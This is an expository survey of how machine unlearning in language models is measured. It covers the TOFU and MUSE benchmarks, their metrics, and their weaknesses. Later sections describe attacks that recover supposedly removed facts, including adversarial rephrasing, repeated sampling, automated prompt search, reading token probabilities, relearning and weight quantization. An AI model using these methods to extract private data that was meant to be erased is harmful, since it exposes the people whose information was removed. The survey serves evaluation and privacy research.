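Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write the 4,000 questions and answers in *TOFU*, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. When they left the details to GPT-4, most of the authors were born in the 1970s, and most of the book titles contained words like "echoes" and "whispers". They therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance. The forget set is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, which is 2, 10 or 20 authors with 20 questions each.

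For each of these questions, Maini and colleagues measure how strongly the model favours the right answer over wrong ones. One question asks which genre an author called Carmen Montenegro writes in. The model trained on one exact wording of the answer, which makes that wording unusually probable, so they use a paraphrase saying that her primary genre is historical fiction. They also use five false answers with the same sentence structure, such as one that names romance. The truth ratio is

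$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(a_i \mid q)^{1/|a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ the paraphrased right answer, $a_1$ to $a_5$ the wrong ones, and $|a|$ the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents keep long answers from scoring low just because they are long. If the right answer scores 0.6 and the wrong ones average 0.15, then $R$ is 0.25. Without any information about the author, a model should find right and wrong answers about equally probable, and $R$ should be nearer 1. It won't be exactly 1 for every question, because some invented facts are easier to guess than others. The reference model shows what ratios to expect.

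### Forget quality is a p-value

Let $F_U(x)$ be the share of forget-set questions on which the unlearned model's truth ratio is at most $x$, and $F_R(x)$ the same share for the reference model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the largest difference between the two,

$$D = \max_x \lvert F_U(x) - F_R(x) \rvert .$$

It then gives a p-value, roughly the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. From the rule that Maini and colleagues give for rejecting that hypothesis, with $n$ and $m$ questions in the two sets, it is approximately

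$$p \approx 2\exp\!\left(-2D^2\,\frac{nm}{n+m}\right).$$

This p-value is the forget quality. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

The test distinguishes the cases that it should. Maini and colleagues compared pairs of reference models trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data, using questions that neither model in a pair had seen, and got p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. When they compared a reference model with one trained on all the data, the p-value was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$.

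But a p-value is an awkward score because it depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the difference. If $D$ is 0.2, forget quality is about 0.40 with 40 questions and about 0.0000002 with 400. The score can therefore fall as the forget set grows, even if the model gets closer to the reference model.

This changes how to interpret the collapse in the two prompt-based methods' scores in the comparison by Gupta and colleagues. If the test used every question in the forget set, in-context unlearning's fall from 0.405 with 40 questions to 0.006 with 400 means that $D$ shrank from about 0.20 to 0.12, and for soft prompts it shrank from about 0.22 to 0.14. So the scores are not evidence that the match with the reference model got worse with scale.

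Maini and colleagues also point out that a useless model could have high forget quality, which is why TOFU has a second score. For example, a model that produces random words may give right and wrong answers the same tiny probabilities, so its truth ratios can resemble those of the reference model.

### Model utility

TOFU uses three sets of questions to test what the model has kept. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists their sizes as 400 questions about the retained authors, 100 about real authors and 117 about general facts. Each set gets three scores between 0 and 1. The first is the probability of the correct answer, and the second is $1 - R$, or 0 if that is negative. The third is ROUGE-L recall, the share of words in the correct answer that also appear, in the same order, in the model's answer.

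Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine scores $s_i$:

$$\text{model utility} = \frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} 1/s_i}.$$

A single low score lowers the harmonic mean much more than it lowers an ordinary average. With eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05, model utility is 0.30, while the ordinary average is 0.72.

None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried in 2024 scored well on both forget quality and utility. When the methods were used to remove facts about two authors from Llama-2-7B, the model stayed useful, but its forget quality never exceeded 0.01. With larger forget sets, some models reached high forget quality but were no longer usable, and some produced gibberish after two passes through the data.

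Scores rose quickly after that. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reached a forget quality of 0.99 on the two-author set with almost no loss of utility. However, it reports every method at the pass where forget quality was highest, which a company with no reference model could not identify. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison, hostile prompts could still recover much of the information from models that scored above 0.91.

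### What owners and deployers want

Lee and colleagues built MUSE around six criteria, three for the owner of the data and three for the company that deploys the model. The owner wants the model not to repeat the text, answer questions about its content, or show any sign of having trained on it, all of which come under thoroughness. The deployer's criteria are utility, scalability and sustainability.

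MUSE's criteria are narrower than the four used here. Its scalability test measures quality as the forget set grows, but not how much computation removal requires, which Lee and colleagues consider negligible next to retraining. MUSE also does not test whether anyone can read the information from the model's internal activity, though Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might want assurance that nobody can.

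To measure verbatim memory, they give the model the first $l$ tokens of each text $x$ in the forget set $F$ and compare its continuation with the real one:

$$\text{VerbMem} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x \in F} \text{ROUGE}\big(f(x_{1:l}),\, x_{l+1:}\big).$$

Here $f(\cdot)$ is the model's output. To measure knowledge memory, they ask questions $q$ with known answers $a$ drawn from the same texts, and average over the set $Q$ of such pairs:

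$$\text{KnowMem} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(q,a) \in Q} \text{ROUGE}\big(f(q),\, a\big).$$

Both scores range from 0 to 100. VerbMem is more relevant to a novelist's copyright complaint, and KnowMem to Anna's complaint about her address. Utility is KnowMem computed on the retain set.

### Too little forgetting and too much

The remaining owner criterion is privacy leakage, which MUSE measures with membership inference. A model usually assigns higher probabilities to text from its training data than to similar text it wasn't trained on. MUSE's test, Min-K% Prob, uses only the least probable tokens in each text. MUSE applies it to the forget set and to holdout texts from the same source that none of the models trained on.

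They summarise the result as an AUC. In MUSE, this is the probability that a random text from the forget set looks less like training data than a random holdout text. At 0.5, the test can't tell the two groups apart. The leakage score compares the unlearned model's AUC with that of the reference model:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}.$$

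The comparison corrects for any difference between the forget and holdout texts that has nothing to do with training.

On MUSE's news articles, the reference model's AUC was 0.47. Before unlearning, the AUC was close to 0, because nearly every article in the forget set looked more like training data than the holdout articles did. An AUC of 0.001 gives $(0.001 - 0.47)/0.47$, or −99.8%, which means too little forgetting. An AUC of 0.978 gives +108%, which means the forget-set articles look *less* like training data than articles the model wasn't trained on, and this also makes them identifiable. Lee and colleagues want the score to be between −5% and +5%.

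A high leakage score means that someone who already has a text can tell it was in the training data. The test requires the text, so a high score doesn't mean that a stranger can get Anna's address from the model. Sometimes a text's presence in the data is itself private, as when the data comes from patients with a particular disease.

### The MUSE experiment

For the news test, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on BBC articles published after the model's release. The articles to forget totaled 0.8 million tokens, and the articles to keep totaled 1.6 million. For the books test, they used ICLM-7B, which had not been trained on the Harry Potter novels. The text to forget was the novels, and the text to keep was a fan wiki about them.

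They tested eight methods, most of them versions of gradient ascent and NPO. These are the results in their 2024 preprint, with news first and books second in each cell:

| Model | Verbatim memory | Knowledge to forget | Leakage (%) | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 / 99.8 | 63.9 / 59.4 | −99.8 / −57.5 | 55.2 / 66.9 |
| Reference | 20.8 / 14.3 | 33.1 / 28.9 | 0 / 0 | 55.0 / 74.5 |
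| Gradient ascent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | +5.2 / −25.0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 4.9 / 0 | 31.0 / 0 | +108.1 / −26.5 | 27.3 / 10.7 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 27.4 / 16.0 | 50.2 / 21.9 | −96.1 / −40.2 | 44.8 / 37.2 |
| NPO | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | +24.4 / −24.3 | 0 / 0 |
| NPO + retain training | 1.2 / 0 | 54.6 / 0 | +105.8 / −30.8 | 40.5 / 22.8 |
| NPO + KL | 26.9 / 17.0 | 49.0 / 25.0 | −95.8 / −43.5 | 45.4 / 44.6 |
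| Task vectors | 57.2 / 99.7 | 66.2 / 52.4 | −99.8 / −57.5 | 55.8 / 64.7 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 / 18.0 | 21.2 / 55.7 | +109.6 / +56.5 | 28.3 / 63.6 |

No method met the leakage target on either set. Gradient ascent came closest, with +5.2% on the news articles, but the resulting model could no longer answer any of the questions. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Lee and colleagues repeat that only one of the eight methods avoids severe leakage.

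The owner's three criteria also gave different results for the same removal. After NPO with retain training, the model could hardly continue the news articles, and the articles looked far less like training data than unseen articles did. But the model still answered questions about them much better than the reference model did. The removal could therefore look excellent or nearly worthless, depending on which test of thoroughness was used.

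The scores of 0 are not ideal either. The reference model scored 28.9 on questions about the novels without having been trained on them, probably in part because the fan wiki covers the same story. A model that scores 0 may have lost facts it was supposed to keep.

Utility fell in almost every case where forgetting worked. According to the preprint's text, every method reduced utility by at least 24%, but the table shows smaller losses for several methods and a slight gain for task vectors on the news articles.

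For the last two criteria, Lee and colleagues tested only gradient ascent, NPO and their variants, and measured only how much of the knowledge meant to be kept remained. They first enlarged the news forget set in steps from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and retained knowledge shrank as the set grew. Then they split the 3.3 million tokens into four removal requests and applied each method to the requests in sequence. Retained knowledge tended to fall with each request, but the total amount removed also grew, so this result alone doesn't show how much of the harm came from repetition and how much from quantity. It also doesn't show whether articles from the first request had become recoverable again by the fourth.

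### What better tuning and newer methods changed

Lee and colleagues trained the gradient ascent and NPO variants with one learning rate and one stopping rule, so some of the poor results may come from the settings. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, gave eight methods 27 tuning trials each on TOFU. They scored each from 0 to 1 on forgetting, on privacy as measured by four membership inference tests, and on utility, then took the harmonic mean. Some of their results:

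| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

SimNPO forgot roughly as much as the reference model and lost no utility, which no method did in the 2024 experiment. But the task was much easier. TOFU has about 0.15 million tokens, less than a fifth as many as MUSE's smaller news forget set.

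The reference model is the target, but its overall score is only 0.58, because the forgetting score keeps rising as a model gets worse at the forget set, even past the level of a model that never saw it. A method could in principle score higher than the reference model by forgetting more than it should. Dorna and colleagues found that combining the scores differently changed the ranking of the methods.

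NPO and AltPO have privacy scores of 0.06 here, but their forget quality was above 0.9 in Gupta and colleagues' comparison. Both scores are meant to measure how closely a model resembles the reference model. Differences in the two groups' models, settings and tuning may explain some of the gap. Dorna and colleagues chose settings by forgetting and utility alone, because a real company would have no reference model for calculating privacy. That choice may have favoured settings that forget too much. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), which adapts TOFU to successive requests, instead picks settings by the harmonic mean of forget quality and utility after the last request, so its tuning relies on a reference model.

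Even scores with the same name may not be comparable. In *TULIP* (2026), "model utility" is an average of ROUGE-L recall rather than the harmonic mean of nine scores. Dorna and colleagues redefine the truth ratio so that a higher value means the model knows more, not less as in the original.

Some researchers have tried to make comparisons fairer. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2025) adjusts the unlearned models until they retain equal performance, then compares how much each has forgotten. Xu and colleagues propose reporting a separate result for each aspect of a removal instead of one total, and setting the pass marks before testing. Separate results seem better because the same numbers matter to different degrees in a privacy complaint and a copyright complaint.

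### Testing the metrics themselves

ROUGE counts matching words whether or not they convey the fact. TOFU's original answer about Carmen Montenegro is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". An answer that keeps the sentence but replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance" matches eight of the ten words and gets a recall of 0.8, while the correct reply "Historical fiction" gets 0.2. Llama-2-7B's average recall was 0.36 before any fine-tuning, when the model could not have contained any facts about the invented authors.

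To test twelve metrics, Dorna and colleagues trained 30 versions of a small Llama model on the facts about 20 TOFU authors, presented in various forms, and 30 on similar text without those facts. A metric is *faithful* if it gives higher scores to the models trained on the facts. They measured faithfulness with another AUC, where 1 is perfect separation of the two groups and 0.5 is chance.

A metric is *robust* if its result still holds after the model is changed. Dorna and colleagues tested this on about 400 unlearned models, leaving out any that had lost more than 20% of their utility or did not count as unlearned by the metric. In one check, they stored the weights at lower precision (quantization), which can't add knowledge. A metric scored lower if it then showed the facts coming back. In the other check, they briefly trained the unlearned model and the reference model on the forget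 set. If a metric rose by 0.2 for the reference model and 0.4 for the unlearned one, it scored 0.5, because the larger rise suggests that the unlearned model had kept some of the knowledge.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to quantization | Robustness to relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
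| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (Min-K%) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength is the largest share of an answer that the model can complete correctly when given the tokens before it. If the model needs the first two tokens of a ten-token answer to complete the rest, the score is 0.8. Exact memorization is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given all the correct tokens before each one.

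The truth ratio was the most faithful of the twelve metrics, but it often missed knowledge that soon came back with training. Membership inference did worst under quantization. Dorna and colleagues cite work led by Zhiwei Zhang in which MUSE's leakage score indicated successful unlearning until quantization reversed the result. They advise against relying on membership inference alone, and the same problem weakens the privacy column in their own ranking of methods.

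This ordering of metrics may not hold for other models. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar test with 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes images as well as text. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, ranked first and ROUGE-L second, although ROUGE had ranked eighth of twelve in the text-only test. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the kind used to calculate forget quality, was the most faithful metric but was less robust than the truth ratio. A variant of Min-K% ranked last in both studies.

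### Facts that researchers planted

Better metrics would not fix problems with the benchmark tasks themselves. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge Thaker and colleagues' critique that popular benchmarks are "weak measures of unlearning progress". They accept that these benchmarks may not reflect how models learn and unlearn in practice, and that the division of data into a forget set and a retain set needs scrutiny.

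Most benchmarks separate the forget and retain sets too cleanly. *DUSK* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to unlearn a news article about an earthquake in Japan, while Wikipedia describes the same earthquake. The model should lose the article's wording and keep the facts. A benchmark can't test this if its forget and retain sets have nothing in common, so *DUSK* uses sets of documents that share some facts.

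Maini and colleagues describe TOFU's use of fine-tuning as a limitation "by design". Their models made five passes over each answer at the very end of training, whereas Anna's address would have appeared on a few pages among trillions of tokens, with much other text before and after. A method that removes recently planted facts may not remove facts learned that way, and TOFU can't test whether it does. A smaller problem, which *OBLIVIATE* (2025) notes, is that information leaking from GPT-4 into the invented biographies may prevent an unlearned model from matching the reference model perfectly.

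When a test uses knowledge from ordinary training, researchers have no model trained without that knowledge to compare against. WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions and works on models as their developers released them. Without a comparison model, researchers can only check whether accuracy falls towards the 25% expected from guessing. *LUME*, by Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, adds real public biographies to invented novels and invented personal records, but it too supplies fine-tuned models as the starting point.

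TOFU also asks a model to forget everything about a person, whereas Anna wants it to forget one address. Maini and colleagues left the removal of single facts for later work. An overall score is a poor guide to any one fact. On the two-author set, a model's forget quality can be above 0.05 even if it still strongly favours the right answer to 12 of the 40 questions, provided that its other truth ratios match those of the reference model. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) used a finer-grained attack and found that existing evaluations underestimate privacy risks.

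## Is the fact gone or only hidden?

Benchmarks mostly test a model once with a fixed list of questions. A stranger looking for Anna Keller can rephrase a question or repeat it a thousand times. If the developer has published the weights, the stranger can also download the model and retrain it. A removal that withstands ordinary questions may fail against any of these methods. Xu and colleagues therefore accept a claim of removal only for the kinds of access that someone has tested, with a limit set in advance on how much of the fact may remain.

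The tests also have to distinguish recovering a fact from guessing it. There are eight common blood types, so a model that has never encountered Anna will sometimes name hers, and eight different guesses will include it. As a negative control, researchers run the same test on the reference model and count only the difference as recovery, but some of the most striking results lack this control.

### Rephrasing the question

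After comparing methods on TOFU, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst attacked the four that change the weights. A second language model rewrote each of the 40 questions about two invented authors in eight styles, including role-play, hypothetical framing and multiple choice, and revised any version that failed. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the right answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

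| Method | Forget quality | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |

The three methods with forget quality above 0.91 had success rates between 72.8% and 75.3%. The abstract pairs that forget quality with success rates of up to 84.3%, but the highest rate belongs to RMU, whose forget quality was lower. Microsoft Research's blog post on the study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), describes a gap between seeming to forget and resisting recovery.

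The size of that gap is unclear because Gupta and colleagues did not attack a model that had never learned the facts. There is reason to expect such a model to score well above zero. The judge's scores correlated at 0.92 with ROUGE-L, which can be high even for a wrong answer. A human annotator checked ten answers and agreed with the judge on seven. Two of the other three were wrong answers that the judge had counted as leaks. One of these said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, and it scored 0.739. The third was a correct answer that scored 0.190, just under the threshold. Ten hand-picked answers and one annotator are too few to estimate the judge's error rate.

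Direct requests for a factual answer, the style closest to the original question, also succeeded in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases. That is odd for models whose forget quality was close to 1. Either the reference model would also "leak" most of the answers by this judge's standard, or forget quality did not capture a large difference between these models and the reference model. Attacking the reference model would have shown which explanation is right.

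Some of the recovery is certainly real. One NPO model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how the professions of an author's parents had shaped his style, which it could not have done by chance.

Asking the same questions in seven other languages produced leaks in only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%), with German highest at 10% and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese at zero. The overall rate isn't comparable with the other figures, because this test involved no adversarial rewriting and measured word overlap instead of using the judge. Word overlap can miss a correct answer in a different script from the reference answer. Gupta and colleagues also give no rate for the original model, which had learned the facts in English and may never have been able to state them in Hindi.

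*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) provides better evidence on rephrasing and includes the control. The experiment produced 820 candidate models using various methods and settings. Some passed as adequate because they matched the reference model on the phrasings used in training. On paraphrases not used in training, their loss on the removed facts was on average 2.82 nats below that of a model that had never learned them, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high.

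Between 77% and 87% of candidates from loss-based methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, failed this check. These methods mostly suppressed the phrasings in their training set. Task vectors and a method that masks certain weights worked better on new phrasings, but did more damage to facts the model should keep. Only 3 of the 820 candidates met all of the study's fixed limits, though the paper attributes this to the limits rather than to the methods.

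### Showing a picture instead of a name

Many current models take images as well as text, so a stranger could show the model a photograph of Anna without naming her. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a fact for one kind of question also removes it for the other. They chose 250 real people, landmarks, films and other things that the models recognised both by name and by picture, and collected facts about them from Wikidata, a public database. They trained one set of models to forget the facts using text that named the target, and another set using text that referred to it through a picture. The tests used different pictures from the training.

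These are the percentages of correct answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model from Alibaba, after NPO had adjusted all its weights:

| Training for removal | Questions by name | Questions with a picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 82.6 |
| With names | 49.8 | 71.0 |
| With pictures | 62.9 | 45.2 |

After removal by name, the model still answered 71% of the questions that came with a picture. Removal with pictures carried over better to questions by name, and this was true of all four methods tested. There is no reference model here, because the models learned these facts in ordinary training. But both columns cover the same facts, so guessing should help about equally in each and can't explain most of the difference.

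The removal was also incomplete within text. The model trained to forget using sentences with names still answered 55.6% of paraphrased questions correctly. On questions that take two steps to answer, as in the family examples of deep unlearning, accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 53.1%. A company that removes Anna's address using sentences that name her should therefore also test photographs and indirect questions.

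### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks take the most probable token at every step, so a model always gives the same answer to the same question. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so their answers vary. If unlearning has made "27" more probable than "14" after "Anna Keller lives at", the benchmark test will always produce "27". A chatbot will sometimes pick "14", and "Linden Street" may then follow with high probability.

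Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this with the expected score of the most revealing answer out of $k$:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\big],$$

where $S_j$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how far answer $j$ reveals the fact. If an answer either reveals the fact or does not, and does so with probability $p$ each time, this becomes

$$\text{leak@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

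If each answer has a probability $p = 0.01$ of leaking the fact, the chance of at least one leak in 100 independent answers is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If $p$ is 0.001, it takes about 1,000 answers to reach the same chance.

Nobody knows $p$ in practice, so Reisizadeh and colleagues generate $n$ answers, count the number $c$ that leak, and calculate the share of all possible groups of $k$ that contain at least one leak:

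$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If one of four answers leaks, half of the possible pairs contain the leak. Considering every possible set of $k$ answers in this way gives a much less noisy estimate than generating only $k$ answers and taking the worst.

They generated 200 answers to each question about 20 TOFU authors, using Llama-3.2-1B. Another model checked whether each answer implied the right one. With unrestricted sampling, the results were:

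| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Reference | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO (a variant of NPO) | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

NPO scored 0.745, but the reference model also scored 0.622, because many TOFU answers are easy to guess in 128 tries. There are, for example, a limited number of genres and capital cities. NPO closed about 69% of the gap between the original and the reference model for a single answer, but only 53% for 128 answers. Repeated sampling therefore exposes knowledge that single answers miss, though far less than the raw scores suggest. Reisizadeh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting.

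One of their own examples shows how easily a guess can look like a leak. The question asks which number will replace a Polish bus route numbered 666, and the answer is 669. In 64 attempts, the model retrained without the news article also produced 669. A full street address is much harder to guess than a bus number near 666, so a leak of "14 Linden Street" would be stronger evidence that the fact remains in the model than most leaks on TOFU.

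Their own method, RULE, samples answers from the model during unlearning, finds the ones that leak, adds them to the forget set and trains again. The resulting model could still answer questions about other authors, and its leak@128 was only 0.041. That is far below the reference model's score, so the model now avoids right answers that an ignorant model would often guess. This would satisfy Anna if strangers can only see the model's text. But unlearning is defined as matching the reference model, which this model doesn't do, and its avoidance of the right answer might reveal that answer to someone who can see the probabilities.

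On MUSE's news articles RULE did less well. Its leak@128 was 0.68, compared with 0.94 for NPO and 0.97 for the original model.

Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled only from the few most probable tokens, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with the number of answers. A company that runs the model on its own servers can enforce this restriction and limit how often anyone asks, but it can't do either once it has published the weights.

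### Searching for a question that works

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) combines rephrasing with many attempts. An attacking language model rewrites a question, a judge scores the answers, and the next round starts from the versions that revealed the most. The search tries up to 4,220 versions per question over five rounds. It needs no access to the weights, but it gives the attacking model the right answer, which a stranger trying to recover the fact would not have.

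The results on 400 questions about 20 TOFU authors, again with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, are percentages of questions for which the judge found a leak:

| Method | Original question | 1,000 samples | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.0 | 45.25 | 60.0 |
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 |
| AltPO | 1.5 | 13.25 | 30.0 |
| Training to prefer "I don't know" | 0 | 4.75 | 22.0 |
| RMU | 0.25 | 1.75 | 16.5 |
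| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0 | 1.75 | 8.25 |

The search found leaks in every method, although all of them had appeared to remove the facts almost perfectly when tested with the original questions. It usually found far more leaks than repeated sampling did.

Rybak and colleagues report no results for a model that had never learned the facts. They argue that no prompt could reliably draw a fact out of a model that had truly forgotten it, but this isn't safe to assume when the attacking model has the answer and thousands of attempts, because a rewritten question can hint at the answer without containing it. The judge seems stricter than the one in the leak@k experiment, where NPO scored 74.5% with 128 answers, compared with 18.75% here with 1,000. Guessing may therefore explain less of these results, but measuring how much it explains would require a control.

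The problem is bigger in their other test, on 100 WMDP questions about biology. The search raised the share of correct answers from 32% to 93% for a model trained to reply "I don't know". After every attempt, the attacking model received the probability of each of the four options, so it could have steered the target model towards the right letter without uncovering any biology. But two methods stayed at 31% and 33% under the same search, so steering doesn't work on every model.

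### Reading the probabilities

Anyone with the weights can see the probability of every possible next token, including tokens the model would never choose. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested what this reveals about personal details like Anna's. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number, and trained two open models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, until the models had memorised every detail. They then used five methods to remove selected details.

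Gradient ascent can make the right answer less probable than every other answer of the same kind, whereas a model that had never seen it would rank it somewhere in the middle. A postcode at the bottom of the ranking stands out as much as one at the top, so Hu and colleagues searched for the right answers among the least probable ones.

After gradient ascent with a KL retain loss, DeepSeek-7B answered questions about the removed postcodes with strings of repeated digits, which counts as perfect forgetting by the usual score. The search still recovered the postcodes with nearly 97% accuracy, measured by matching characters. The forget set for this task held the postcodes of only five people, so the result shows that the weakness exists, but not how common it is.

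As a negative control, Hu and colleagues applied the same search to a model trained without the removed details. Its score did not change on postcodes and insurance numbers, and changed only slightly on the other details. The postcodes the search found in the unlearned model therefore came from that model, not from the test.

Training a model to reply "I don't know" failed in a different way, because it taught the model to refuse but left the dates almost untouched. When the model was asked ordinary questions about years of birth, its average error was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the tester made it fill in a year instead of refusing, the error fell to 0.03. On Qwen3-8B, the error fell from 0.57 to 0.08.

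NPO resisted recovery comparatively well, probably because its weakening updates keep the answer from falling to the bottom of the ranking. But it removed the facts less thoroughly in the first place, especially years of birth. It also left traces of the postcodes. When Hu and colleagues collected many of the model's most probable postcodes, the best match was closer to the truth than the best of an equal number of random guesses. More generally, they found that settings that resisted recovery often substantially damaged the model's utility.

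Another test that needs the weights cannot reliably show whether a model still holds a fact. Soft token attacks add a few learned vectors to a question and adjust them until the model produces a chosen sentence. Earlier research had used them as evidence that unlearned models still held the removed facts. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, repeated the attack on Llama-2 with TOFU. The attack needed an average of 2.95 vectors to produce the answers from a model trained on the invented authors, between 3.06 and 3.40 from models unlearned with seven different methods, and 3.07 from a model never trained on TOFU. None of the differences was statistically significant.

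Chen and colleagues then used the attack to extract strings of random characters that were almost certainly not in any training data. One vector was enough to extract 150 characters, and ten were enough for over 400. The attack tailors the vectors to an answer the tester already has, so the information can come from the vectors instead of the model.

### Retraining on related facts

Anyone who can change the weights can also try a relearning test. If the tester trains the model on the removed facts and it can then state them, that proves little, because the model may have learned them afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by dividing the removed facts into two groups, neither of which could be inferred from the other. They retrained the model on one group and tested it on the other. In Anna's case, the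 tester would retrain the model on other people's removed addresses and then ask for hers. The model can't infer Linden Street from those addresses, so if it answers correctly, her address was still in the weights.

For facts from ordinary pretraining, this restored about 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. TOFU tests facts added by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger also warn that such tests may overestimate how well a removal resists retraining.

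*Beyond Forgetting* reports similar results for RMU and related methods. Fine-tuning on a few texts from the forget set, or related to it, fully restored the removed knowledge. One test used only five texts. Retraining on hazardous biology texts also restored knowledge of cybersecurity, which those texts could not have taught.

In the same experiments, fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which it did, so the result may depend on the method or the data. This matters because companies often fine-tune open models for their own purposes and could restore removed facts without meaning to. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) proposes two tests. In the first, researchers retrain the model on 10% or 30% of the forget set and test it on the rest. In the second, they retrain it on 1,000 ordinary instruction-and-answer examples.

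A rise in accuracy after retraining can also mean that a damaged model has recovered its general abilities. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), retraining Zephyr-7B after gradient ascent raised its accuracy on the forget set by 16.5 percentage points. Its general accuracy rose from 26% to 55% at the same time, so the retraining had repaired a broken model. After RMU, retraining raised forget-set accuracy by about 28 points from near chance, the largest gain on Zephyr-7B, even though the model's general abilities had not collapsed. To distinguish the return of removed facts from general recovery, *Open-MMUnlearning* reports the change on the removed facts alongside the change on a matched set of retained facts.

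Another control is to retrain the reference model in the same way, as Dorna and colleagues did when they tested their metrics. *UNO* (2025) applies this control to image generators. The removed kind of image returned more slowly than in the reference model when the dataset was handwritten digits, but faster when it was photographs of faces. Each result came from a single run, but they suggest that success on one dataset doesn't guarantee success on another.

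### Rounding the weights

Sometimes facts return without anyone trying to recover them. People who run an open model on their own computer often store its weights with fewer bits to save memory. With 4 bits, each weight can take one of only 16 values. Suppose these are 0.01 apart, with one at 0.025. If unlearning has moved a weight from 0.024 to 0.022, both the old and new weights round to 0.025, which erases the change. With 8 bits there are 256 values across the same range, so the old and new weights usually stay distinct.

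Protecting the model's other abilities makes this problem worse, because methods that do so tend to change the weights very little. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that models unlearned this way retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%, while rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

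A rounded unlearned model should be compared with the original model at the same precision, since rounding also lowers the original's recall. On MUSE's news articles, rounding to 4 bits reduced the original model's score for verbatim continuation from 58.4 to 34.2, and its score for questions about the articles from 63.9 to 54.4.

Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that rounding alone brought back very little private information after any of the four methods they tested. They suggest that separate personal details behave differently from connected knowledge. Their settings may also have changed the weights too much for rounding to undo, since it can only reverse small changes. Rounding did make some details easier to find when they combined it with their search of the probabilities. A developer that publishes weights should therefore test the rounded versions that people will use.

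### Which methods held up

The ranking of the methods depends on the test:

| Test | Least recovered | Most recovered | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased questions, 3B model | NPO, 72.8% | RMU, 84.3% | Not tested |
| Search for a question, 1B model | Gradient ascent + retain training, 8.25% | SimNPO, 60% | Not tested |
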